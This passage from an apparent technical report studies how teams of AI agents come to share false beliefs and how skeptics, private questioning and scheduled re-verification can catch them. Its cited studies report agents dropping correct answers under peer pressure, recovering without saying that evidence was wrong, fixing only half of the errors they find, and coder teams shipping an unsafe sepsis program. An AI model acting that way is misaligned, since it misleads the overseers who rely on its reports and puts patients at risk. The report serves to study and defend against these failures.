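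Counting each source only once can also discard real information. Three agents that each take a fresh reading from one thermometer know a little more than one agent does, because some errors come from taking the reading rather than from the thermometer. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) simulated sources that each issued three reports. When the reports' errors were independent, three agreeing reports were worth three opinions. They were worth 1.27 when the errors had a correlation of 0.6, and one when the reports were exact copies. When Claude Opus 5.5 was told to count each source once in the independent case, it did so in all 744 tests, and its probability estimates moved further from the correct ones.

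### A contradicting result that the team explains away

A false belief about the world will usually lead to a result that doesn't fit the belief. The sign to look for is an explanation that an agent adds only to protect the belief, such as "the sensor must be faulty" or "the file must have moved". Searching logs for such remarks takes little effort, but it works only if agents notice the conflict and write it down, which they often don't do.

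*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested how agents respond to bad search results. The researchers started with runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question that required several searches. They removed one result that the answer depended on, or replaced it with an irrelevant or wrong one, then let the agent continue with tools that worked normally. The experiment covered 3,175 runs, with three models and six kinds of alteration. The agent still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that were judged. In 54.8% of the judged runs, it reached the correct answer without ever acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when a result was missing or plainly irrelevant, but usually not when it was wrong but fluently written.

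Silent recovery is good enough for a single agent answering a single question. In a team, the false claim stays in the shared store, and no one tells the other agents that it is wrong. The recovered agent may still count as a supporter because it never withdrew its agreement. The next agent that reads the store can make the same mistake, and if it also sees the recovered agent's correct result, it has no explanation for the conflict. Recovery is probably also harder in a real project. The experiment used questions that the agents had already answered correctly, and accurate search results could still supply the answers. In a real project, the only document about a sensor might give the wrong unit, and then no search will reveal the right one.

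*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measures noticing a failure separately from recovering from it. In 1,920 trials with six models, agents treated a failure as a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool reported an error, but 58.8% of the time when it returned a well-formed wrong value. Asking agents to check after every tool call did not eliminate this difference. Agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where none existed, so an agent's complaint is a reason to check for a problem, not proof of one.

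A team is sometimes right to explain away an anomaly, because sensors break and files move, so a single anomaly is weak evidence that the shared belief is wrong. The evidence is stronger when the team needs a different excuse for each of several anomalies and one alternative belief would explain them all.

### Private answers that differ from public ones

An agent may state the team's view even though its own reasoning didn't lead to it. A coordinator can check for this by questioning each agent separately, with the other agents' answers removed from that agent's context, and comparing its reply with what it said in the group. This takes one extra model call per agent.

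Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for such hidden differences inside the models. They used questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify Spain before it can answer Madrid. The agent first answered alone, then answered again after three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. As it began its second answer, Ni and Zou examined its internal activations with a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a model is inclined to produce before it produces them. They measured how often the original middle step (Spain) was among the 100 highest-ranked tokens and subtracted the rate for an unrelated control, so a score of 0 means the middle step appeared no more often than the control.

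A second version hid the agent's own first answer from it. The table covers only agents that answered correctly at first, and its scores are for those that then gave in.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Score for original step | Gave in, first answer hidden | Score for original step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
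| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

After agents abandoned their first answer, those running three of the four models still represented its premise when that answer was visible, and those running all four did when it was hidden. The models must therefore be able to work out the premise again from the question. Because agents can change their vote while still representing the old premise, a count of public votes can exaggerate how far a team has been persuaded.

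The researchers do not claim that the agents secretly believed their first answer. Artificially adding the original middle step to the activations restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, but had almost no effect on the other two models. A low score is also inconclusive, because agents ordered to state a given answer often showed no trace of the original step, although nothing had persuaded them to drop it.

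Other parts of the project failed. In a basic check where the researchers told agents which letter to report, an earlier method for reading multiple-choice answers from the activations ranked the agent's own choice first in 0 of 1,000 cases. In free debates among three copies of a model, a first-round vote based on internal readings was no more accurate than the stated vote for any of the four models. Taking these readings also requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial models usually lack, and the main tests covered only facts that the models already knew.

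Hiding the first answer has a large effect on at least some models, so a simpler practice is possible: agents can write down their answers before they read anyone else's and keep them in view during the discussion. Comparing private and public answers is much less useful when agents sincerely believe a claim, because an agent that read a false note and found it plausible will repeat it in private.

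### A fresh agent with only the raw data

A team can also start a new agent without notes, messages or memory, give it the original data and ask it to redo one step. This takes as much work as the step itself, and the team must have kept the data. If the new agent reaches a different result, the team has a specific disagreement to investigate. The team can run this check on a schedule, or an agent assigned to object can request it; later sections cover both.

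The new agent must not see the answer it is checking. In another version of Ni and Zou's experiment, agents that had not answered before saw the three peers' answers first, and they gave the peers' wrong answer in 43% to 77% of cases. Asking an agent to "confirm that the readings are in Fahrenheit" is therefore a much weaker check than asking "Which unit are these readings in?"

If the new agent runs on the same model, it may repeat the mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed experiments that asked gpt-4.1, an older model, each difficult science question 50 times. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Bara found a correlation of 0.72 between a small model's errors in separate readings of the same memo. By the formula above, 32 such readings are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. A different model is a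 better choice, although the measurements above suggest that it will also share some of the errors.

Asking about the opposite claim can expose some errors that two models share. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each model separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the check doesn't require knowing the right answer. Depending on the dataset and method, this check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. It cannot catch a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

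### What the temperature team could have noticed

On day 1, all five agents hold b0, which traces back only to the outdated document. That is reason enough to check the unit before anyone edits an alarm that protects the machine, though b0 may still be true.

Sensor 4's apparent −1 °C and the machine's apparent 21 °C, about room temperature, also fit badly. The team attributes the −1 °C to a faulty sensor. That explanation is correct, which makes the unit error especially hard to notice. Nobody questions the 21 °C because it looks like good news. If the readings are in Celsius, the machine is at 70 °C, which makes sense for a running machine, and only sensor 4 still needs an explanation.

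Questioning the four agents privately would probably reveal nothing, since they had read the note and had no reason to doubt it. A fresh agent given only the readings and a description of the machine could do better, as long as nobody gives it the outdated document. It should conclude that the readings alone don't show which unit they are in, and ask for other evidence, such as the manufacturer's data sheet or a reading that a person takes with a hand-held thermometer. A thermometer reading of about 70 °C would give the team a second evidence root that contradicts b0.

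## Designated skeptics

When every agent in a team accepts a claim, none of them has a reason to challenge it, so the people who run the team can appoint a skeptic, an agent or person whose task is to challenge what the team believes. Skeptics differ in what they see, what they may do and how the team settles their objections.

| Design | What it sees | What it may do | How the team settles an objection |
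|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | The same material as the team | Must argue against the belief, whatever it thinks | The team discusses the point and decides |
| Sincere dissenter | The same material, sometimes with evidence of its own | Argues for a view it holds | By discussion or vote, usually with the dissenter outnumbered |
| Outside observer | The team's record, without having done any of the work | Comments or gives a separate verdict | The team takes the verdict into account or ignores it |
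| Blocking reviewer | The piece of work that needs approval | Withholds approval | Work stops until the author satisfies the reviewer or someone overrules it |

In the temperature example, a devil's advocate would argue that the readings are not in Fahrenheit whether or not that was true. Its objection is therefore not evidence about the unit, although its arguments might prompt another agent to look again. A sincere dissenter might be an agent that had read the manufacturer's data sheet. An observer could point out that the whole team relies on one document. A blocking reviewer could stop the change to the alarm file on day 3 until someone had checked the unit.

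### Assigned objection in human groups

Management researchers have compared three ways for a group to reach a decision. In devil's advocacy, some members criticise a proposal without offering another. In dialectical inquiry, some members build a rival proposal on opposite assumptions, and the group debates both. In the consensus method, members talk until they agree.

Earlier experiments had found that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, two kinds of structured conflict, led to better strategic decisions than consensus did. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked for the reason. Groups that used either method produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, but consensus groups did not. Structured conflict seems to help a group use abilities its members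 already have.

De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 summary by Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. They add that the benefit of disagreement disappears quickly as conflict becomes more intense. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* that both techniques have outperformed reliance on expert advice without conflict. Dialectical inquiry, which uses a rival proposal, may be more useful than criticism alone. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers played a business game, and dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positioning than devil's advocacy or consensus.

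These comparisons don't show whether an assigned objector is as useful as a person who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared the two. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that the researchers had written in advance but presented as coming from other members of her group. A first ballot showed that two members shared her preference for a low award. In some groups a third member, person B, also agreed. In others B argued for a high award, either as B's true opinion or because the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases. The participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

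Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison of sincere dissenters and devil's advocates, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their initial view. In their own experiment, they varied whether the group knew the devil's advocate's real opinion and whether that opinion matched the assigned one, and they measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. The sincere dissenter was more effective than every version of the devil's advocate.

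An interview in Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, suggests that people cannot properly argue with someone who is only pretending to disagree. It also supports having at least one challenger, because a majority's power lies in its unanimity. A single open challenge makes it easier for others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong. It is an open question whether AI agents also discount an objection when they know that its author was told to object. Researchers could test this by showing the skeptic's instructions to some teams and hiding them from others.

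### A review unit that nobody had to answer

Israeli military intelligence has had a permanent devil's advocate for decades. According to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, the army set up a unit to question its assessments after Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, as a commission of inquiry had recommended. The United States considered a similar mechanism after the same war, but the initiative produced no decision, according to *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*.

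Fifty years later the Israeli unit challenged a false belief and had no effect. In September 2023 the prevailing assessment was that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred from attacking. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's head sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, and repeated the argument at two intelligence meetings. Hamas attacked on 7 October.

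The account comes from a letter that the officer wrote two months after the attack. A single correct warning is also weak evidence of the unit's accuracy, because a unit that exists to object will sometimes be right by chance. A fair assessment would require knowing how many of its other warnings proved wrong.

The decision-makers had other evidence. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, describe how junior analysts and border sentries reported Hamas's preparations several times. One senior officer replied that such a warning sounded "imaginary". Hanauer and Connell blame leaders who would not question their assumptions and an intelligence service that left dissenters outside any formal process of analysis. The unit could read the intelligence and speak to the right people, but when it objected, no one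 had to test the assessment or act more cautiously in the meantime.

### Observers with no evidence of their own

Yan and colleagues ran an experiment with 120 stories in which five agents try to work out where an object ended up, and one of the two witnesses to the last move lies. They added three observers who had seen none of the events but read the agents' public testimony and discussion. In the passive version, the observers read the finished record and voted separately. In the active version, they commented after each of the three rounds, and the other agents read their comments before updating their judgements.

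| Passive version | Majority for the true location | Majority for the false location |
|---|---|---|
| The four honest participants | 31 runs | 51 runs |
| The three observers | 32 runs | 18 runs |

The observers reached the true location about as often as the participants did and settled on the false one much less often, even though the observers needed only two of three votes for a majority and the participants needed three of four.

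When the observers took part in the discussion, false majorities fell by 90%, but true majorities fell too. The observers cited the true and false testimony about as often as the participants did but rarely endorsed either, so more runs ended without a decision, including some in which the team would otherwise have found the object.

Staying undecided was reasonable, because the testimony in these stories fits either location. The experiment shows that an outsider can stop a team from being more certain than its evidence allows, but it was not designed to test whether an outsider could find the truth.

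The observers also seem to have become less independent of the discussion over time. In the second round, they mostly went back to the original testimony, and their statements were on average 0.9 retellings from it, compared with 3.0 for the participants. By the third round, the observers' average had risen to 4.8. An observer may therefore be most useful if it gives its verdict before reading much of the team's argument.

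### How rarely agents overturn a wrong majority

An objection has no effect unless other agents change their minds. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, studied whether they do, using logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. Teams of three or four agents debated one character at a time, and each agent could then revise its answer.

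Agents that started in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents that started in a wrong majority found the right answer much less often, at 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and 3.6% for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of its teams. In a regression, moving from a wrong majority to the right answer contributed more to a team's final accuracy than any other change of position, especially in the larger puzzles. This is partly by construction, since an agent that corrects its answer raises the score directly. Still, it shows that an effective skeptic would contribute most by helping agents in a wrong majority reach the right answer.

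Teams completely solved 17% of the four-character puzzles before debate and 69% afterwards. Every agent had all the information from the start, so the gain came from better reasoning. Teams also did better when they began without a clear majority, which suggests that a skeptic's task is easier before a team agrees.

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) compared the effects of good and bad objections. Four small open models each answered 2,500 questions alone, then answered again after seeing the answers of six simulated colleagues. The models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when the colleagues were divided and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the colleagues were divided and 51.5% when all six were right.

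The design exaggerates the difference between these effects. In the divided groups, three colleagues gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer had the most support. Moving to six correct colleagues is therefore a smaller change than moving to six wrong ones. The questions a model initially got wrong were also probably harder. The colleagues gave no reasons, and reasons may matter more for correcting an error than for causing one.

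For a skeptic, the differences between models matter at least as much. The table shows how often each model changed its answer when all six colleagues agreed on a different one.

| Model | Abandoned a correct answer when all colleagues were wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when all were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
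| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B accepted almost any correction from a united group, including a false one, while Gemma-2-9B resisted nearly all of them. Asking the models to reflect before answering made them less willing to change their answers at all. Giving one colleague in a divided group a title such as "team leader" raised harmful changes from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly reduced helpful ones. A title may therefore make a skeptic more influential without making the team more accurate. If a skeptic supplies reasons and evidence, the other agents can at least check them.

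### Deciding whether a minority is right

A team also needs a way to decide which dissenters to believe. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three agents from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The agents ended up split two to one on 686 of them, and the minority was right in 175 of those cases (25.5%). That share ranged from 14.0% on a test of what pronouns refer to to 47.0% on one set of common-sense questions.

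The researchers compared several rules for overturning the majority. One used a separate language model, GPT-4o, as a judge that read the whole debate. Another used a small statistical classifier trained on 22 features of the debate, such as how much agreement each side received and whether the minority kept its position and offered new arguments.

| Rule | Wrong majorities corrected | Right majorities overturned | Net change in accuracy over all questions |
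|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The judge found more correct minorities than the classifier did, but it overturned so many correct majorities that the team would have done better without it. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that the judge shared with the debaters, which is plausible because different models often make the same mistakes. But the judge also lacked the classifier's training on past debates with known answers, and the researchers had tuned the classifier's threshold separately for each set of questions. With one threshold for all questions, the gain was at most 1.1 points.

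The classifier did best in mathematics, where all 11 of its interventions were right. On the common-sense questions, three of five were right. A minority that identifies an arithmetic error gives the others something definite to check, whereas several answers to a common-sense question may seem reasonable. The classifier works only when agents disagree, so it cannot help a unanimous team.

### Reviewers and a safety lead

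The Israeli unit had no power to delay anything, but giving a reviewer that power doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of review in teams of Claude models. One project manager and eight coders built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, which was impossible with the data supplied. The researchers recorded what share of cases the program caught.

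Programs built by teams often caught far fewer cases than those built by a single agent. The difference was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, though only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

In the teams with review, a coder could not finish its part until a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the manager approved it. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not work either.

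Appointing a safety lead was more effective. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed it to change any file. The most reliable arrangement combined this lead with a written safety specification, which the manager shared with all the coders.

To find out why, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the assembled program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each improvement these three behaviours accounted for.

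| Change to the ordinary team | More sepsis cases caught | Share accounted for by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Safety specification | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 points | 62% |

The safety lead apparently helped because somebody ran the whole program and acted on the result. The specification seems to have helped by making the coders more cautious about their own parts. These explanations rest on statistical associations, which were weaker in a second task, a news recommender. In that task, the lead and the specification each helped inconsistently, and using both was again the most reliable.

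The sepsis task involved a neglected safety goal rather than a false fact, so it is only indirect evidence about shared false beliefs. It is relevant because a team can keep assuming its program is safe if nobody runs it, just as five agents can each approve calculations about a machine's temperature without anyone measuring it.

### Whether a skeptic needs evidence, independence and power

One explanation for these results is that a skeptic helps only if it has evidence the team lacks, makes different mistakes from the team, and can hold back a claim. The experiments suggest that all three are useful, but none is always necessary.

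A team needs new evidence when its existing evidence cannot settle the question, as in the stories by Yan and colleagues, but not when it has reasoned badly from sufficient evidence. The agents solving logic puzzles improved without new facts, and so did the human groups that used structured conflict. A skeptic also doesn't need to have the evidence at the start. The safety lead had no private information about the patients but could get results by running the program.

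Independence matters most when a skeptic has to judge arguments, because a judge with the same blind spots as the debaters may find the same bad argument convincing. The safety lead ran on the same model as its colleagues and still helped. Sharing a model matters less when the lead can test a program on real data, since the test can show that the program misses sick patients even if every agent expected it to work. The lead still has to choose a suitable test and interpret the result correctly.

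Power to hold back a claim is not enough, since reviewers with that power failed to close the gap in the sepsis task. It is also not always necessary, since false majorities became much rarer when active observers could only comment. The Israeli case suggests that this power matters when the people or agents in charge can ignore a sound objection. None of the experiments varied all three conditions at once, so they cannot show how much each one adds to the others.

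What a skeptic needs therefore depends on why the team is wrong. If the temperature team has only an outdated document, the skeptic needs access to a thermometer or the data sheet. If the team has the data sheet but has misread it, it may be enough for the skeptic to read it afresh. If one agent has reported the correct unit and the others have ignored it, somebody needs the authority to stop the next action.

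### The cost of false alarms

A skeptic that objects to true beliefs takes up the team's time and may persuade it to abandon them. How often its objections are right depends on its skill and on how many of the team's beliefs are false to begin with. Let π be the share of beliefs that are false, s the share of false beliefs that the skeptic challenges, and f the share of true beliefs that it challenges. The share of its objections that are right is then

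πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The results of He and colleagues give realistic values for s and f. Their GPT-4o judge sided with the minority in 70 of the 175 cases where the minority was right and in 94 of the 511 where it was wrong, so s was 40% and f was 18.4%. For the classifier, s was 22.3% and f was 1.8%. In those debates π was 25.5%, and 43% of the judge's interventions were right.

Suppose instead that a team has 1,000 accepted beliefs, of which 20 are false, and that checking one objection takes ten minutes.

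| | Skeptic with the judge's rates | Skeptic with the classifier's rates |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs challenged, out of 20 | 8 | about 4 |
| True beliefs challenged, out of 980 | about 180 | about 17 |
| Share of objections that are right | 4% | 21% |
| Time needed to check them all | 31 hours | 3.6 hours |

The skeptic with the judge's rates is as skilled as before, but only 4% of its objections are right because false beliefs are now much rarer. Accepting every objection would make the team abandon about 180 true beliefs to get rid of 8 false ones, while ignoring them all would leave every false belief in place. It is usually sensible to check the belief when the skeptic objects, and to keep or suspend it until the result is in. The rates are only illustrative, because He and colleagues measured them on questions that agents already disagreed about. A skeptic facing a unanimous team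 would have no debate to learn from and might do worse.

A check is worth making when the probability that the objection is right, multiplied by the loss a correction would prevent, exceeds the effort of checking. If that probability is 4%, the preventable loss must exceed about 24 times the effort; at 21%, it must exceed about five times. Few objections to a folder's name would pass this test, but an objection to b0 passes easily because a thermometer reading takes minutes and the team could lose the machine if the alarm stays silent until 122 °C.

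The temperature team could therefore let its skeptic comment on any belief but block only actions where a mistake would have serious consequences. On day 3, the skeptic would block the alarm edit and keep the previous setting until somebody had measured the temperature. If it missed that edit, it could still block the email to the supplier on day 4. The other agents could continue any work that did not depend on the unit.

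## Periodic re-verification

In periodic re-verification, a team rechecks accepted beliefs on a schedule or at set moments, whether or not anyone has objected. Objections alone may not be enough, because a false belief that everyone shares may not look doubtful even to a skeptic.

### What a check involves

An agent that carries out a check:

1. picks a belief according to a rule, without waiting for it to seem suspicious;
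2. goes back to the evidence root, such as the original document or measurement, and not to the team's summary of it;
3. records the result, the date and the source it used;
4. sets a time or event for the next check.

In the temperature example, checking b0 (the belief that the unit is Fahrenheit) against the shared note would only compare the belief with itself. Checking the original source may not be enough either, because the outdated document does give the unit as Fahrenheit. An agent that reopened it would confirm b0 and give it a new date. If the record names the source, the next agent can check b0 against a different one, such as a hand-held thermometer.

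Agents in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, share memories about a code repository and store each one with citations to specific lines of code (GitHub, 2026). Before using a memory, an agent opens the cited lines. If they contradict the memory, the agent stores a corrected version. If they support it, the agent can store it again with a new date. When GitHub planted false memories that cited irrelevant or missing code, the agents consistently found and corrected them. This was a favourable test, because opening the citation was enough to expose the error. The agents could also check each memory against the code it described, whereas an agent checking a belief about a sensor may have only a document, which can itself be wrong.

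Agents may find an error and still not fix it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents doing command-line tasks. They tried to verify their finished work 99.5% of the time, and 92.7% of the errors they reported were real. But their checks missed many errors, and they repaired only 49% of the errors they had correctly detected. A team should therefore leave a failed check open until someone has confirmed the repair.

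### Choosing the moment

Fixed intervals are the simplest rule, but they give a folder's name as much attention as the unit on which an alarm depends.

A belief with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it. Website certificates, which show a browser that it has reached the real owner of a domain, work this way. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), certificate issuers and browser makers agreed to cut a certificate's maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Issuers will also have to recheck the domain after 10 days instead of 398. According to the ballot, a certificate is accurate when issued but becomes less likely to be accurate over time. Issuers can also revoke a certificate early, but this protects users only if several parties act in time, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

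Expiry protects a team of agents even when nobody suspects an error, provided that the software withholds expired entries. However, true beliefs expire too. When GitHub launched Copilot's shared memory in January 2026, it set all memories to expire after 28 days. According to GitHub's later documentation, the system deletes memories that go unused for 28 days, and the timer may restart when an agent validates and uses one. Renewal is only as reliable as the check it depends on, so if agents kept renewing b0 by rereading the outdated document, b0 would never expire.

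An agent can re-check its beliefs before irreversible or dangerous actions, such as the alarm edit and the email to the supplier, where a mistake would do the most harm. This takes little work if such actions are rare, but the agent has to know which beliefs an action depends on. These checks also miss errors that cause harm through many small, reversible steps.

Another option is to check beliefs more often when more depends on them. Agents don't reliably do this by themselves. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six inherited memories, each linked to its source, and let them look up two before making a business decision. One memory warned against repeating a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. Looking up the warning's source showed both records, but agents did so in only about one episode in five. In the main run, 34 of 150 decisions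 followed the newer record. When Nakayashiki replaced one of the agents' two lookups with a lookup of that source, 145 did.

That intervention required knowing in advance which memory was outdated. A rule that doesn't require this also worked in a related test with three warnings, one of them outdated. Agents told to prefer memories that state a limit on one of their options followed the newer record in all 150 decisions, compared with 16 without the rule. Showing them the date of the latest record for each memory made no measurable difference. The rule suited this test because the outdated memory was a limit on the most tempting option. It would not direct agents to b2, "no extra cooling is needed", because b2 removes a limit. Giving agents four lookups instead of two also helped, raising the share of episodes in which they chose the warning's source from 17% to 89%.

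### Letting a program choose

Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, had a program choose the checks. An agent running a small model, Qwen3-8B, worked for 2,000 steps in a simulated world. It started with 26 true notes, but paths then closed and settings changed without notice. Each deliberate check took an action that the agent could have used for its task.

The program estimates the probability q that a note is out of date. Checking a note in use is worth qℓ, where ℓ is the loss from relying on it if it is false. Checking a suspended note is worth (1 − q)g, where g is the benefit of using it if it is true. The program multiplies this value by how often the agent uses the note and how long the answer should stay useful, then divides by the resources the check requires. It runs the check if the result exceeds a threshold, which rises when the budget is tight. Notes in use that are almost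 certainly true and suspended notes that are almost certainly false therefore get few checks. The program also uses evidence from the agent's ordinary work, such as when the agent takes a path and finds it open.

The table compares rules that could each spend at most 12 actions per hundred steps on checking.

| Rule | Success on steps where checking could matter |
|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% |
| Random checks | 60.8% |
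| Fixed intervals | 61.4% |
| Check at any doubt | 61.9% |
| ERRAND | 71.9% |

Without a limit, ERRAND spent 11.0% of its steps on checks. Checking whenever there was any doubt took 70.7% of steps, yet its success rate was 4.5 points lower than ERRAND's with the limit. In another test, a schedule based on assumed rates of change succeeded 68.3% of the time at first, but only 46.7% once the real rates no longer matched the assumptions.

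All the notes were true when written, so these experiments test beliefs that go out of date. They don't show how well the method would find a belief like b0, which was false from the start.

### How often to check

Suppose a check costs c, a belief becomes false λ times per hour on average, and each hour that the error stands costs ℓ. If the team checks every T hours, the checks cost c/T per hour. An error is about equally likely to arise at any point between two checks, so it stands for T/2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is

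c/T + λℓT/2.

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + λℓ/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T* = √(2c/(λℓ)).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a check takes 4 agent-minutes (minutes of one agent's work), an error arises once per 200 hours, and an uncaught error wastes 30 agent-minutes per hour. The best interval is then T* = √(2 × 4/(30/200)), or about 7.3 hours. Checks and errors together use about 1.1 agent-minutes per hour, half for each. Doubling or halving the interval raises that total by only 25%, so rough estimates are good enough. If an error did 100 times as much damage per hour, the team should check ten times as often, about every 44 minutes.

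The formula comes from the study of equipment whose failures stay hidden until someone inspects it. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* balances the same two costs and also gives a schedule for when the probability of failure is unknown. In *Inspection policies*, Kaio and Osaki (1988) allow the failure rate to change over time and derive a rate of √(λℓ/(2c)) checks per hour, which is 1/T*. In their numerical comparison, the total cost under this approximation was about 0.5% higher than under the exact optimum.

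Computer operators use nearly the same formula to decide how often to save a running job. Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) gives the interval as √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures). This is T* when c is the time to save and a failure loses one hour of work for each hour since the last save. In Young's example, saving took 15 seconds and failures came every 14.72 hours on average, so the best interval was 21 minutes. Young assumes that operators notice a failure at once. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that the formula remains a good approximation when operators notice errors late, as long as the delay is short compared with the time between errors.

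### Checks that miss errors

If each check has an independent probability b of missing an error, the error survives b/(1 − b) extra intervals on average. It then stands for T/2 + Tb/(1 − b) hours, which equals T(1 + b)/(2(1 − b)). Kaio and Osaki use the same factor. The best interval becomes

T* = √(2c(1 − b)/(λℓ(1 + b))).

With b = 0.5 and the other figures unchanged, T* falls from 7.3 to about 4.2 hours, and the total cost rises by 73%.

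But repeated checks by one model are not independent. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), models listed objects in images and items on screens. Of the items a model missed, it missed 73% to 99% on every repeated attempt, depending on the model and the data. On a related task, a second call to GPT-6.1 caught 4 of its 23 errors, while a different model caught 14. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, every model tested was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced the answer itself, even though the researchers hid which model had written it.

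This can reverse the advice to check more often. Suppose the check always catches one half of the errors and never catches the other. Checking more often doesn't help with the second half, so only half the error rate belongs in the formula, and T* rises to about 10.3 hours. The team would do better to check less often with that model and use the resources saved for another model or a physical measurement.

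The formula also assumes that an error wastes as much agent time in its first hour as in its tenth. In practice, agents keep drawing conclusions from the error, as Chae and colleagues saw when they delayed their audits from 2 steps to 20. If the loss starts at 30 agent-minutes per hour and rises by 10 with each hour the error goes uncorrected, the best interval between checks falls from 7.3 to about 5.0 hours.

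Many false beliefs are false from the moment an agent writes them down. If 2% of new beliefs are false, each false belief wastes 30 agent-minutes per hour, and 40 hours of work remain, then the expected loss from leaving a new belief unchecked is 0.02 × 30 × 40 = 24 agent-minutes. That justifies a reliable four-minute check when the belief is recorded, before periodic checks begin.

### Corrections that arrive late

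A checker needs time to read a claim and find evidence, and the team may have moved on by the time it replies. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models this with agents that each hold a numerical estimate. In every round they move towards one another's estimates, while a verifier pulls each estimate towards the truth in proportion to the error it had δ rounds earlier. If influence between agents is mutual, the equations for the team separate into independent ones. Without a constant source of new error, each has the form

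x(t+1) = a x(t) − β x(t−δ).

Here x is one component of the team's error, a is the share of that component that would remain after a round without the verifier, and β is the dose, or strength of correction. If β is too large for the delay of δ rounds, the estimates overshoot the truth by more each time. For a between 0 and 1, the limit on β is 1 at a delay of one round. At longer delays the limit depends on a. As a approaches 1, the limit approaches 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)), which is 0.618 for a delay of two rounds and 0.285 for a delay of five.

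The table shows an invented case with a = 1 and a delay of two. The estimate has been 10 too high for several rounds when correction begins.

| Dose β | Error at start | Round 3 | Round 6 | Round 9 | Round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 1.0 | −2.6 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 10 | −14.0 | 0.4 | 21.2 | −23.3 |

With the stronger dose, the estimate is already 6 too low after round 2, but the verifier is still responding to the old error of 10 and pushes the estimate down further. Staying below the limit doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because an agent that keeps introducing the same error can keep the team's estimate steady but wrong.

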